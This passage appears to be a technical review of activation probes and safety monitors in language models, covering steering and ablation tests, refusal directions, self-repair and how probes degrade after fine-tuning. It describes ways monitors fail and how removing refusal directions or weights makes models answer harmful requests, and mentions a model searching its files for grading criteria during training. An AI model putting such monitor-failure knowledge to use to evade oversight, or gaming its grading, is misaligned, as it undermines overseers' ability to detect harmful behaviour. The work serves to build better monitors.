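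Karne took half of the harmful requests and averaged the shift in the guard's activations from the indirect version of each request to the blunt one, which gave an "explicitness" direction at each of eight layers. Karne then took the indirect requests from the other half that Gemma had answered and added the direction to the guard's activations, leaving the text unchanged. At α = 1, the vector added at each layer is as long as the average shift from indirect to blunt wording.

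The table shows the share of requests that the guard flagged. For the third column, Karne removed the part of the explicitness direction that lies along the guard's harm direction and rescaled the rest to the original length. The direction in the fourth column came from indirect and blunt versions of harmless chats.

| α | Explicitness | Explicitness, harm part removed | Explicitness from harmless chats | Random |
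|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.26 |

Adding half a step along the explicitness direction raised the flag rate from 0.26 to 0.91, while a step of the same length in a random direction raised it only to 0.28. Explicitness in the activations is therefore enough to change this guard's verdict. A direction derived from harmless chats had much the same effect (fourth column), so the explicitness direction is unlikely to work only because it contains traces of harmful subjects.

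With the harm part removed, half a step still raised the rate to 0.57, about half of the original increase, while the guard's reading along the harm direction rose by only 0.2 standard deviations. The guard's verdict must therefore depend on something besides that direction. What remains of the added vector could still carry information about harm because, as Karne notes, a single difference of means rarely captures all of it. Rescaling also makes the remaining parts longer than they were in the original vector, so half is not an exact share of the effect.

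The half step is also larger than it sounds. Karne made the push at eight layers, and the residual stream carries each addition forward, so the pushes can accumulate. At α = 0.5 the guard's harm reading rose by 2.4 standard deviations, while actual rewording moved it by an average of 2.1 between the softest version that Gemma answered and the blunt one. The push at α = 0.2 is a fairer guide to the effect of wording because it raised the reading by only 1.2. The flag rate still more than doubled, to 0.57, so the main result doesn't depend on an unnaturally strong push. At α = 2, even random pushes damaged the guard and its flag rate fell to 0.07, which is why Karne reports nothing beyond α = 1.

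All the steered requests were harmful, so every added flag was correct. Steering harmless chats the same way would test more directly whether bluntness causes false alarms. Karne tested only one text guard and did not steer any activation probe or the activations that such a probe reads, so the experiment is only evidence by analogy that probes mistake blunt wording for harm.

### How a correlated direction can pass

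Adding a large multiple of a direction can change behaviour even if the direction is only correlated with the true cause. Suppose that refusal depends only on u·h, where u is a unit vector, and that the model refuses once u·h has risen by 1. A researcher tests another unit vector, d, whose cosine with u is 0.2. Only 4% of d's squared length lies along u. The rest might reflect chemistry, blunt wording or anything else more common in the harmful training examples.

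Adding 5d raises u·h by 5 × 0.2 = 1, and the model refuses. Adding five units of a typical random direction would change u·h by only 0.08. So d has a much larger effect than the random control, its effect grows with α, and subtracting it makes refusal less likely. It passes the usual tests of sufficiency even though nearly all of it is irrelevant to refusal.

If adding a direction d has an effect only when the addition is much larger than the normal variation along d, that is weak evidence that the direction matters in everyday use. Suppose prompts normally differ by only about one unit along d. Adding 5d then produces activations that the model would hardly ever compute from real text, while a one-unit change would raise u·h by only 0.2, which is too little to cause a refusal on its own.

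Even adding a small amount of a direction to the activations can't show that this direction alone is the cause. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. The directions differed geometrically, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Someone who tested only one could easily have mistaken it for the model's refusal signal.

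Steering also adds the signal artificially, so it can't show that the signal contributed to the behaviour in an ordinary run. Testing for that requires removing the direction and checking whether the behaviour disappears. *A necessity check for linear safety probes* cautions that removing a direction may not stop a behaviour, even if the direction detects or steers it.

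## Testing a direction by removing it from the activations

To remove a direction from a model's activations, researchers replace the activation h with

h' = h − (h·d)d

where d is a vector of length one. The product h·d is the reading along d. Subtracting that much of d sets the reading to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to d as it was. This is projection ablation. Afterwards, a probe whose weights point along d gives every text the same score, because only its constant b is left.

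A direction is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour stops, or at least becomes rarer, without it.

Removing a direction can show that it is a poor match for the one the model uses, even when steering along it works. In the earlier toy example, the model refused once its reading along u reached 1, and d had a cosine of only 0.2 with u, yet adding 5d caused a refusal. Suppose a harmful request gives the activation 3u. Its reading along d is 0.6, so removing d lowers the reading along u by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, to 2.88. This is still above 1, so the model still refuses.

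Setting a reading to zero can also change the activations too much. Suppose the reading is 12 on harmful requests and 8 on harmless ones. A neutral value would be 10, and zero is far below the model's normal range. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, express such changes as doses on a scale where 1 is the normal value, 0 is the midpoint between two contrasting prompts and −1 is the value for the opposite prompt. Zeroing the harmful request's reading is a dose of −5. If the behaviour then changes, the cause may be the size of the disturbance.

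### Detecting, steering and silencing

The 2026 post *A necessity check for linear safety probes* distinguishes whether a direction can detect a behaviour, whether it can steer the behaviour, and whether removing it stops the behaviour. The tests covered four model families and two behaviours, refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy). They compared directions from a difference of means with directions from logistic regression. The table shows whether removing each direction made the behaviour less frequent.

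| Model and behaviour | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | yes | yes |
| Gemma-2, refusal | no, refusals rose by 3 points | yes |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | yes | no |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | no | no at three of four training checkpoints |

According to the post, all the directions could steer, and they detected the behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91. But it also lists an AUROC of 0.49 for the difference of means in Mistral, which looks like a failure to detect. The other failures are more worrying for anyone who relies on detection and steering alone. Neither extraction method was reliably better.

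The post's explanation is a confound in the difference of means, like the weight on chemistry in the first toy example. Suppose the prompts a model refuses are more formal than the ones it answers. If formality dominates the direction, removing the direction mostly removes formality, and the model still refuses.

This could even explain a rise in refusals. Suppose d = 0.2u + 0.98v, where v is formality, and a very informal harmful request has the activation 3u − 5v. Its reading along d is 0.6 − 4.9 = −4.3. Removing d sets that reading to zero by adding 4.3d, which raises the reading along u from 3 to 3.86.

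The post looks for a confound by finding the axis along which examples of the same class differ most, removing it from the activations, and computing the difference of means again. A cosine near 1 between the old and new directions suggests that the confound was small. The cosine was 0.12 in Mistral and 0.54 in Gemma-2, while in Llama-3 it was at least 0.92 on refusal and 1.00 on sycophancy. Removing Gemma-2's new direction lowered refusals by 17 points, whereas removing the old one had raised them by 3.

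The correction can also discard part of the real cause, since examples within a class may differ most in how harmful they are. For Llama-3's refusals, the correction made the direction slightly less effective. The post therefore keeps the original direction if the cosine is at least 0.80 and otherwise uses the corrected one. It then removes the chosen direction at every token and accepts it only if the 95% confidence interval for the change in behaviour lies entirely on the expected side of zero.

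Across 22 cases, this procedure recovered all 17 usable directions and rejected the other five. This result overstates how well the procedure works, because the procedure includes the removal test that decides whether a direction is usable. The cosine only helps choose between two candidates. The author also fitted the 0.80 cut-off to the same data. No cosine fell between 0.55 and 0.92, so any cut-off in that gap would have led to the same choices. The author is least confident that the cut-off will carry over to other behaviours.

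### A signal stored twice

All of this assumes that projecting out a direction removes the information the probe used. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that it usually doesn't.

Suppose a model stores a yes-or-no fact y twice, so that its activation vector is h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first number. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read y just as accurately from the second number. The effect on the model's behaviour depends on which copy the later layers use.

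| Later layers read | Old probe | Refitted probe | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first number | fails | perfect | breaks down |
| the second number | fails | perfect | unchanged |

In both rows, the activation still contains y after the direction is removed. So if the model's behaviour doesn't change, that doesn't show it can do without y, and if the behaviour breaks down, that doesn't show y was gone.

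Jiang checks the removal by training a fresh probe on the altered activations. If this probe regains the original accuracy, the removal has not erased the information. The experiments used small sequence models trained on formal tasks, such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones or how deeply its brackets are nested. In 58 of 60 runs, the fresh probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy after one direction was removed. On the bracket task, removing the direction lowered a transformer's task accuracy by close to a third, but the fresh probe was still perfectly accurate.

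I think a breakdown is still useful evidence for someone choosing what to monitor, if it is larger than the damage from removing other directions. It shows that later layers depend on something the removal disturbed, though not necessarily on the fact itself.

Random directions are a weak comparison because the activations may hardly vary along them, in which case removing one changes almost nothing. Jiang also used energy-matched controls, which are random directions whose readings vary by an amount within 20% of the probe's. Across 32 combinations, the model lost at most 0.4% of its accuracy above chance when these were removed. Deleting a lot of variation therefore doesn't fully explain the larger losses from removing a probe's direction.

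The same measurement can show that a negative result is uninformative. In a pretrained model called Mamba, the probe's direction on the odd-or-even task carried no more variation than a random one. Removing it lowered accuracy by 0.02%, which is not evidence for or against the model using the information.

The evidence on whether models store extra copies of the harm signal is mixed. Llorente-Saguer projected a harm direction out of activations from four small chat models and refitted the probe. When the activations were maxima over the prompt's tokens, the refitted probe's AUROC averaged 0.598 and was close to chance for both Qwen models, so most of the readable signal seemed to lie along one direction. But removing a direction found at the last token barely reduced detection from the token maxima. These probes were trained on only 100 examples per class, and a larger training set might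 recover more of the signal.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a clearer case of information surviving the removal of a direction in a language model. After a truth direction was removed, the answer could still be fully decoded from the rest of the activation. The paper calls its ablation result "uninterpretable rather than negative", which seems right.

### Erasing a whole subspace

If removing one direction isn't enough, researchers can refit the probe, remove the new direction, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance. The removed directions span a subspace. Deleting that subspace while the model runs is a better test of necessity than deleting one direction, but it also does more damage, so Jiang compared it with deleting random subspaces of the same size.

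The table gives results for a small transformer whose activations have 128 entries. The loss is the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that disappeared.

| Task | Directions removed | Loss, probe's subspace | Loss, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | about 96 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Combining permutations | about 96 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Bracket depth | 100 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Bracket depth | 32 | 0.83 | 0.04 |

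On the first two tasks, removing a single direction lowered performance by no more than 4.9% for any model tested. Most of the models could not do the task without the larger subspace, so the small effect of removing one direction did not show that the information was unimportant. On the bracket task, 100 directions make up so much of the activation that removing even a random set is destructive, so the comparison at 32 directions is more informative.

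One training run shows what a convincing negative result might look like. After Jiang removed 23 directions from the activations at one layer of a small Mamba model, a newly trained linear probe did no better than chance, but the model still solved the odd-or-even task. A linear probe could not read whatever information the model still used at that layer. That information may have been encoded nonlinearly, and this method does not remove nonlinear encodings.

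Full erasure gets harder as models grow. In pretrained models with 130 to 160 million parameters, even removing 256 directions brought the probe down to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. Chat models have much wider activations, so a developer may have to settle for partial erasure and report how much a newly trained probe can still detect.

LEACE is an alternative that needs no repeated fitting. According to *LIBERTy* (2026), it uses a formula to remove all linearly encoded information about a concept while distorting the rest as little as possible. *LIBERTy* applied it only to concepts that can be absent, such as a medical symptom. Harmful intent fits that condition better than subject matter does, since a request can lack harmful intent but always has a subject.

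### When later layers make up for the loss

A behaviour can also survive because later parts of the model compensate for the removal, an effect called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) illustrates this with a toy model in which a correction stays at zero while a signal is intact and replaces the signal if someone changes it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found self-repair in several model families after removing single attention heads, which are parts of a layer's attention module. The compensation was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes exceeding the original effect.

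Ahmad and colleagues think that much of this compensation is already present before the removal. Suppose a signal adds 10 to a model's tendency to refuse, and a later neuron always subtracts 30% of the signal, so the normal total is 7. Removing the signal eliminates both the 10 it added and the 3 the neuron subtracted, so the total falls by 7 rather than 10. The neuron appears to have changed its behavior to offset the removal, although it followed the same rule throughout.

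If a backup switches on, its response to a gradual change should stay flat and then jump, whereas constant opposition should give a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues changed the main truth signal by graded amounts in four chat models judging statements true or false. Of the 81 later components they could test, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those worked against the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at strengths between them fairly well. But they had selected components that write words about truth or falsity, so the proportion working against the signal may not hold for other components.

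Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in ordinary runs, too, each layer's update tends to reverse part of the previous layer's update in five of seven model families, with an average cosine of about −0.2. A probe could therefore read something that the next layer would cancel anyway, so removing it would change little.

Arditi and colleagues removed their refusal direction at every layer, which stops later layers from writing it back. But the model can still carry the same information along a different direction, so it is also worth refitting a probe at the later layers to check for this.

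### A rejected direction as a negative control

One way to check that removal does not simply disrupt the model is to remove a direction that has already failed validation. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) did this in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, a study of models that abandon a correct answer when the user objects. They built each direction by comparing cases where a model abandoned its answer with cases where it kept it on the same question. To pass validation, a direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70 and had to outperform directions built from shuffled labels.

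| Model | AUROC | Validation | Change in reversed answers, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | failed | −2.1 | −5.9 to 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | passed narrowly | +1.4 | −2.0 to 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | passed | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Only removing the best direction had a clear effect, reducing reversals by about a quarter. The rejected direction had outperformed its shuffled-label comparison, so a researcher who looked only at statistical significance would have kept it.

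Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that probe quality predicts whether removal matters, but three models are limited evidence. The two Qwen intervals overlap heavily, so removing the rejected direction might have had a smaller effect that the test missed. That direction also came from a smaller model, so removing a rejected direction from Qwen2.5-7B itself would have been a cleaner control.

Their conclusion also seems to conflict with *A necessity check for linear safety probes*, where removing directions with much higher AUROCs did not stop the behaviour. The difference may come from the training examples. When these compare different outcomes for the same question, a probe has less chance to score well by recognising the question, so its AUROC may better reflect the behaviour itself.

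Tiwari and colleagues removed SAE features from Gemma-2-9B's activations. Removing 16 features that ranked highly both for the truth probe and for the model's answer changed the model's answers to 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed its answers to 27%. Removing an equally sized set that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6% of answers, and removing a random set changed 1%. The probe-only features changed the probe's output the most, so a large effect on a probe is poor evidence of an effect on the model's answers.

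The gap narrowed when the team chose features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing the shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, and removing the probe-only features changed 8.5%. Removing the shared features also did not make the model more truthful. In one test, it changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four from "False" to "True".

### Separating kinds of refusal

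Removing a direction can change one behaviour while barely affecting another that normally occurs with it. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3, the refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, but the model's moral judgements hardly changed. Those judgements apparently do not depend much on the refusal direction.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, looked for separate signals within refusal. They compared harmful requests with self-referential ones, such as questions about the model's hidden instructions, which Gemma-2-9B also refuses. For each kind of request, they picked the 250 SAE features at layer 20 whose activity differed most between those requests and ordinary questions, then set those features to zero.

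| Features removed | Harmful requests refused | Self-referential requests refused | Ordinary questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Harm features | 55% | 100% | 0% |
| Self-reference features | 95% | 35% | 0% |
| Random features | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Removing each set mainly affected its own kind of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found less separation when steering with directions for different kinds of refusal, which had much the same effect. Removal can distinguish signals even when adding any one of them is enough to cause a refusal.

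The 35% figure exaggerates the effect, because the classifier behind it looks for typical refusal phrases. When a language model classified the replies, formal refusals of self-referential requests fell from 65% to 40%, while evasive replies rose from 35% to 50%. Only 10% were neither, so removing the features mostly changed how the model declined. The samples were also small, with 10 to 20 test prompts of each kind.

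Steering gave a similar result for wording. Khindkar and Povarova added the harm direction while the model was declining self-referential requests. The model still usually refused, but words and phrases typical of safety refusals rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.2 for random directions. A monitor that reads this direction during a reply could therefore be responding partly to the style of the refusal. The phrases counted included stock ones such as "I cannot provide", so some of the increase reflects more formulaic wording.

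### Producing harm and recognising it

A separation that matters more for false alarms comes from removing some of a model's weights, the fixed numbers it learns in training, instead of directions in its activations. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for weights that help a model produce harmful answers. For each weight, they estimated how much less likely a harmful answer would become if that weight were zero, by multiplying the weight by the gradient of the loss. They then set the highest-ranked weights to zero, except those also important for ordinary tasks.

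This removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. To get past refusals, the team started the model's reply with the opening of a compliant answer. The table shows how the models performed before and after.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after | Qwen2.5-14B before | Qwen2.5-14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of replies, 0 to 1 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
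| Harmful requests recognised as harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanations of harm, 1 to 5 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Correct answers to trivia questions | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |

Removing the selected weights largely eliminated the models' ability to give harmful answers, but they could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Removing an equal number of random weights of similar size had essentially no effect. In a test on Llama with refusal also disabled, the harmfulness score still fell from 0.67 to 0.35, so extra refusal does not fully explain the drop.

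Orgad and colleagues describe recognition as largely intact, but the third row is a substantial exception. After the removal, Llama classified almost a third of harmless requests as harmful. It still had the concept of harm but applied it much too broadly.

This suggests that a monitor for harmful replies could look for signs that the model is producing a harmful answer, rather than for its judgement of the request. A model that correctly refuses often recognises and explains the harm without producing the harmful answer. If producing that answer has its own detectable pattern in the activations, a probe for the pattern could give a low score during a refusal and a high score when the model begins to help.

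Orgad and colleagues removed weights and did not train a probe, so it is an open question whether such a trace exists. It may also be hard to find at a single layer. Removing refusal weights from five to seven consecutive layers was enough to disable refusal, but no run of layers spanning a quarter of the model or less reproduced the full effect on harmful answers.

The weights also seem to contribute to the model's answers to some harmless requests. Removing them raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions about personal finance from 2% to 70%. A probe that detected the weights' activity might therefore still raise false alarms when the model gives ordinary advice on subjects close to those it has learned to refuse.

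## Choosing a monitor's target by its causal role

Orgad and colleagues' experiment suggests choosing a probe's target by its causal role in producing harmful help. The argument for doing so has three steps:

1. A monitor for harmful replies should follow the internal state that produces them.
2. A signal that passes steering and removal tests is part of that state.
3. A monitor that reads such a signal should therefore raise fewer false alarms on refusals, and it should hold up better on new data because the model needs the signal to do harm.

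The first step doesn't account for effects, which can be as useful to a monitor as causes. A smoke alarm detects a fire by its smoke, and a probe on the reply tokens can similarly detect harmful instructions that the model has already begun to write. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe for Beam on labelled chunks of text, and in their replay it stopped most of the attacks that had worked before.

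More than one internal state may also lead to harmful replies. A model can comply with a harmful request because it represents the request as harmless, or because it represents the harm but fails to refuse. A signal that matters in one case may be absent in the other, so a monitor built on it may miss a whole class of attacks.

### The outcome decides which signals pass

Steering and removal tests show that a signal affects the behaviour the researcher measured. The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found passes both tests, but the behaviour measured was refusal, so a monitor that reads this direction flags requests that the model refuses. Mishra and colleagues found that Latent Guard at the template token works much like a refusal direction. It flagged 94% of the harmful prompts that a typical model refused and 18% of those the model answered.

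The outcome therefore has to be harmful compliance, but that isn't specific enough. Removing the refusal direction makes a model answer harmful requests, so the same direction with its sign reversed passes a test for harmful compliance. It would be useless as a monitor, because the refusal reading is also low when the model answers a harmless question. The table shows what four idealised signals would do.

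| What the signal represents | Adding it to a refused harmful request | Alarm on a correct refusal | Alarm on a harmless answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous subject | still refused | yes | no |
| Refusal | still refused | yes | no |
| Willingness to answer | answered | no | yes |
| Producing harmful help | answered | no | no |

Only the last signal suits a monitor for harmful replies, but the steering test in the second column can't distinguish it from willingness to answer. A developer also has to check that the signal affects harmful help more than help in general.

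Measurements of a direction's effect should cover the whole reply. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes pushing models along a refusal direction on questions they had answered wrongly. With a strong enough push, nearly all the replies opened with refusal words, but only about a third ended as refusals, and the rest went on to answer. A test of only the first words would have greatly overstated how often the direction causes refusals.

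The steering test in the second step has another weakness, because a signal's effect can change sign with the context. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes SAE features related to transgressive actions, such as destroying files without permission. Steering experiments showed that these features encouraged such actions in some contexts and discouraged them in others, where they made the transgression more salient and so led to caution or refusal. A feature's average effect across both kinds of context could therefore be close to zero even if it matters in each.

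### Evidence that causal signals travel better

The best support for the third step comes from a study of correct answers rather than harm. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly after they changed irrelevant features of the prompt, such as its language or spelling.

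The team first located the activations that the model uses to solve each task. In the PriceTag task, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. A model that solves this properly should compute whether the price is above the lower bound. To locate this comparison, the team ran the model on one prompt and replaced part of its activation with the matching part from another. For example, the first prompt might ask about a $7 item with bounds of $5 and $9, and the second about a $3 item with the same bounds. If the replaced part carries the comparison with the lower bound, the model's answer to the first prompt should change from yes to no. The team used an optimiser to search for the part whose replacement best produced the expected answers.

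They then trained ordinary probes to predict correctness, either at these causal sites or at the prompt's last token. The table gives the probes' AUROCs. Each figure for altered prompts averages the results for two kinds of change.

| Task | Last token, familiar prompts | Causal site, familiar prompts | Last token, altered prompts | Causal site, altered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price between two bounds | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
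| Which name completes a sentence | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Facts about entities | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Following an instruction | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

In the first and third tasks, the probes were equally accurate on familiar prompts, so a developer choosing by that accuracy would have had no reason to prefer the causal site. The probe at the causal site did better on altered prompts. In the last two tasks, the probes did not differ, apparently because the last token was itself the causal site.

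In 8 of the 10 tests with altered prompts, Huang and colleagues got their best results from counterfactual simulation, which doesn't use a probe. This method takes the causal part of the activation from a new prompt, inserts it into runs on prompts that the model has solved, and checks whether the answers change as they should. Each inserted copy requires a separate run, so the method would lose the main advantage of probes, which is that they need little extra computation.

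In these tasks, the researchers also knew, at least roughly, what a correct solution would have to compute, but nobody has a comparable account of how a model comes to give harmful help. Some signals in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these signals easily whether or not it gets the right answer. The "infectious disease" feature in Gemma may have the same problem, since it could be active whatever the model does next.

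### Why the most accurate fit can miss the cause

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how fitting a probe for accuracy can lead it to a direction that the model hardly uses. They studied probes that predict a number, fitted by minimising squared error, and they split the activations into directions along which the data vary independently. The weight on each direction is

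w = covariance with the target / (variance along the direction + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ sets the penalty on large weights. Suppose the activations vary a lot along one direction, with a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the target. Along another they barely vary, with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001, which might be noise. Without a penalty the weights are 0.25 and 10, so the quiet direction dominates. With λ/n = 0.1 they become 0.24 and 0.01.

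The team tested this on Llama-2-7B with people's years of birth. In one person's activation, they replaced the value along the probe's direction with another person's, then checked whether the model's predicted decade moved to the second person's. For comparison, they also trained a direction directly on the outcome of such swaps.

| How the team chose the direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error in the decade after a swap |
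|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Accuracy, with the penalty that worked best in swaps | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Effect of swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 |

Emneby and colleagues also got an error of 13.7 with no swap, so the most accurate direction had essentially no effect on the model. The direction chosen by its effect was the least accurate for reading the birth year, which suggests that choosing a monitor's direction this way could lower its recall. But they measured the reading errors on the same 8,000 examples they used to fit the probes, and each probe had 4,096 weights. With that many weights, an unpenalised fit would explain about half of the variance in pure noise, so the most accurate direction's advantage would probably shrink on new people.

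Developers usually choose the size of this penalty by accuracy on held-out examples, but Emneby and colleagues suggest choosing it by the effect of interventions.

Two directions can also be equally accurate but differ in their effect. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, a refusal probe refitted on activations from before a rescaling step was as accurate as the original, but pushing along its direction had half the effect.

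### A good sensor need not be a cause

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) gives the strongest evidence against the third step. Xun tested six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in their training. At each point, Xun trained a probe to read the right answer to simple tasks from the model's activations, then added the probe's direction to the activations to see whether the model's answer moved the same way.

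The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.990 from training step 1,000 onwards, at every model size. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, adding a probe's direction had no more effect than adding random directions of the same length. In the other five, the effect was in the wrong direction four times and helped once. Xun concludes that probes can work for detection long before their directions work for steering.

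The null results are less certain for the two largest models, where measurement noise was about twice the largest effect in the study. The tasks were also simple contrasts between answer formats, in models without chat training.

A more important limit is that, early in training, the probe on the largest model detected a property of the prompt that had little to do with what the model was about to write. The probe could read the right answer almost perfectly, but the model's own output ranked the right answers barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.524. Such a probe is enough for a monitor of misuse attempts, which should flag a harmful request whatever the model does with it. But a monitor for harmful replies has to follow the model's behaviour, and here Xun's probes would have failed.

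*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) makes a similar case for sensors. One SAE feature indicated whether a name had a particular grammatical role in the prompt. Its AUROC stayed at 1.00 when the prompts were reworded, although removing the feature then had less effect on the model's output. The paper recommends AUROC for judging a monitor and ablation for judging an intervention. However, the role of a name is also a property of the prompt, so the result doesn't settle how to choose a monitor for the model's behavior.

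Anthropic's system card has an example closer to behaviour. The company compared contrasting texts to find SAE features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, then monitored those features during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. It flagged transcripts in which a feature's peak activity was in the top 1% of a reference set. In one flagged episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched its file system for the criteria for grading its work. Monitoring these features therefore detected real misconduct, although nobody had selected them by their causal effects. The features also fired when the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction that involved it, so Anthropic used Claude to filter out those cases before people reviewed the rest.

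No published study appears to have checked whether targets chosen by causal tests produce fewer false alarms on correct refusals than targets chosen by accuracy. Mishra and colleagues come closest, but they compare refusal directions with harm probes, and they didn't choose any monitor's target for its effect on harmful compliance. The case for causal targets therefore rests on an analogy with correct answers. This makes causal tests a reasonable way to shortlist candidates for a monitor, but the final choice should be based on the candidates' error rates on refusals and answers.

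### A selection procedure, with a worked candidate

Suppose a developer wants to stop a model from giving hazardous biological instructions and could monitor either of two signals. The first, "dangerous biology", might be an SAE feature that is active on texts about pathogens. The second is "giving hazardous instructions", which the developer hopes to find in the activations as the model writes.

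Before testing either, the developer should write down the target event, for example "the reply contains usable steps for making or spreading a dangerous pathogen". A refusal that names the pathogen or an explanation of safe laboratory storage doesn't count. People or a language model can then label whole replies by this rule.

The next step is to collect a balanced set of examples in which each hazardous request appears once with an answer and once with a refusal, as do harmless questions on the same topics. A model with good safety training will rarely answer the hazardous requests, so some of those answers may have to come from jailbreaks.

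The developer can use these four groups to look for a direction specific to hazardous help. Suppose the average activation during a reply is the sum of a baseline and up to three vectors: t if the request is hazardous, c if the model answers, and g if both are true.

| Group | Average activation |
|---|---|
| Hazardous, answered | baseline + t + c + g |
| Hazardous, refused | baseline + t |
| Harmless, answered | baseline + c |
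| Harmless, refused | baseline |

Subtracting the second row from the first leaves c + g, which mixes hazardous help with answering in general. Subtracting the fourth row from the third leaves c. Subtracting c from c + g gives g, the candidate direction.

In practice, g will also reflect the vocabulary of hazardous answers unless some refusals and harmless answers use the same terms. If g is too small to detect, a probe can still combine the readings along t and c, and the developer should test that combination.

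A developer who starts from SAE features can save work by ranking them by both how active they are and how closely they align with a probe's weights. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features this way for a truth probe, removing them changed the model's answers on 17.6% of statements, compared with 6.1% for the 16 best-aligned features.

The candidates then go through the two causal tests, steering and ablation. *Probing is not enough* proposes an audit called SIEVE that runs both tests only on probes that have already been shown to read the property without relying on surface features. Steering along the candidate direction should raise the share of complete, coherent replies that contain hazardous instructions, and by more than steering along control directions does. In ablation, the developer removes the candidate direction during jailbreaks that normally work and checks whether hazardous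 instructions become rarer while ordinary biology answers stay intact. The developer then refits a probe to see whether the same information remains elsewhere in the activations.

The developer should next set the threshold using real traffic that includes refusals. In the earlier example of a million requests, the model correctly refused 900. A monitor with a false-alarm limit of 1% may raise about 10,000 false alarms, so it could flag all 900 refusals and stay within the limit. The developer should therefore set a second limit for correct refusals alone, such as 5%. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, thresholds allowed alarms on 10% of harmless conversations, but monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of the refusal twins on most of the ten models that ran them.

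Finally, the developer measures recall on requests that the model answers. Karne argues that every evaluation of a monitor should report this measurement. The invented figures below show a pattern that would justify choosing the second candidate.

| Test | "Dangerous biology" | "Giving hazardous instructions" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless biology questions refused, before and after adding the signal | 3% → 35% | 3% → 4% |
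| Refused requests that become hazardous answers when the signal is added | 1% | 24% |
| Jailbreaks that yield hazardous instructions, before and after removing the signal | 60% → 57% | 60% → 18% |
| Refusal twins flagged | 78% | 5% |
| Answered copies flagged | 80% | 70% |

The first candidate's causal effect is on refusal. It flags slightly more of the answered copies and would look better in a test without refusals. It could still be useful for finding accounts that keep asking about pathogens.

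The last two rows should count for more than the causal tests. If a third candidate flagged 5% of the twins and 75% of the answered copies but had no effect when added or removed, it would be the better monitor on this data. But it might depend on something peculiar to the test set, so the developer should try it on new topics and new styles of attack before relying on it. The developer should also run the procedure on a probe chosen only for its accuracy, with the same training data and the same two limits, to supply the comparison missing from the literature.

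### Why the tests have to be repeated

Developers may compress a deployed model or train it further on a customer's data, often while still using the old probe. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze them, and tested them after 12 such updates. The table shows how often a probe's AUROC fell by at least 0.05.

| Update | Probes with a large drop |
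|---|---|
| Quantisation (storing weights or activations less precisely) | 1–3% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA (training a small set of added weights) | 43% |
| The same fine-tuning on a quantised model | 54% |

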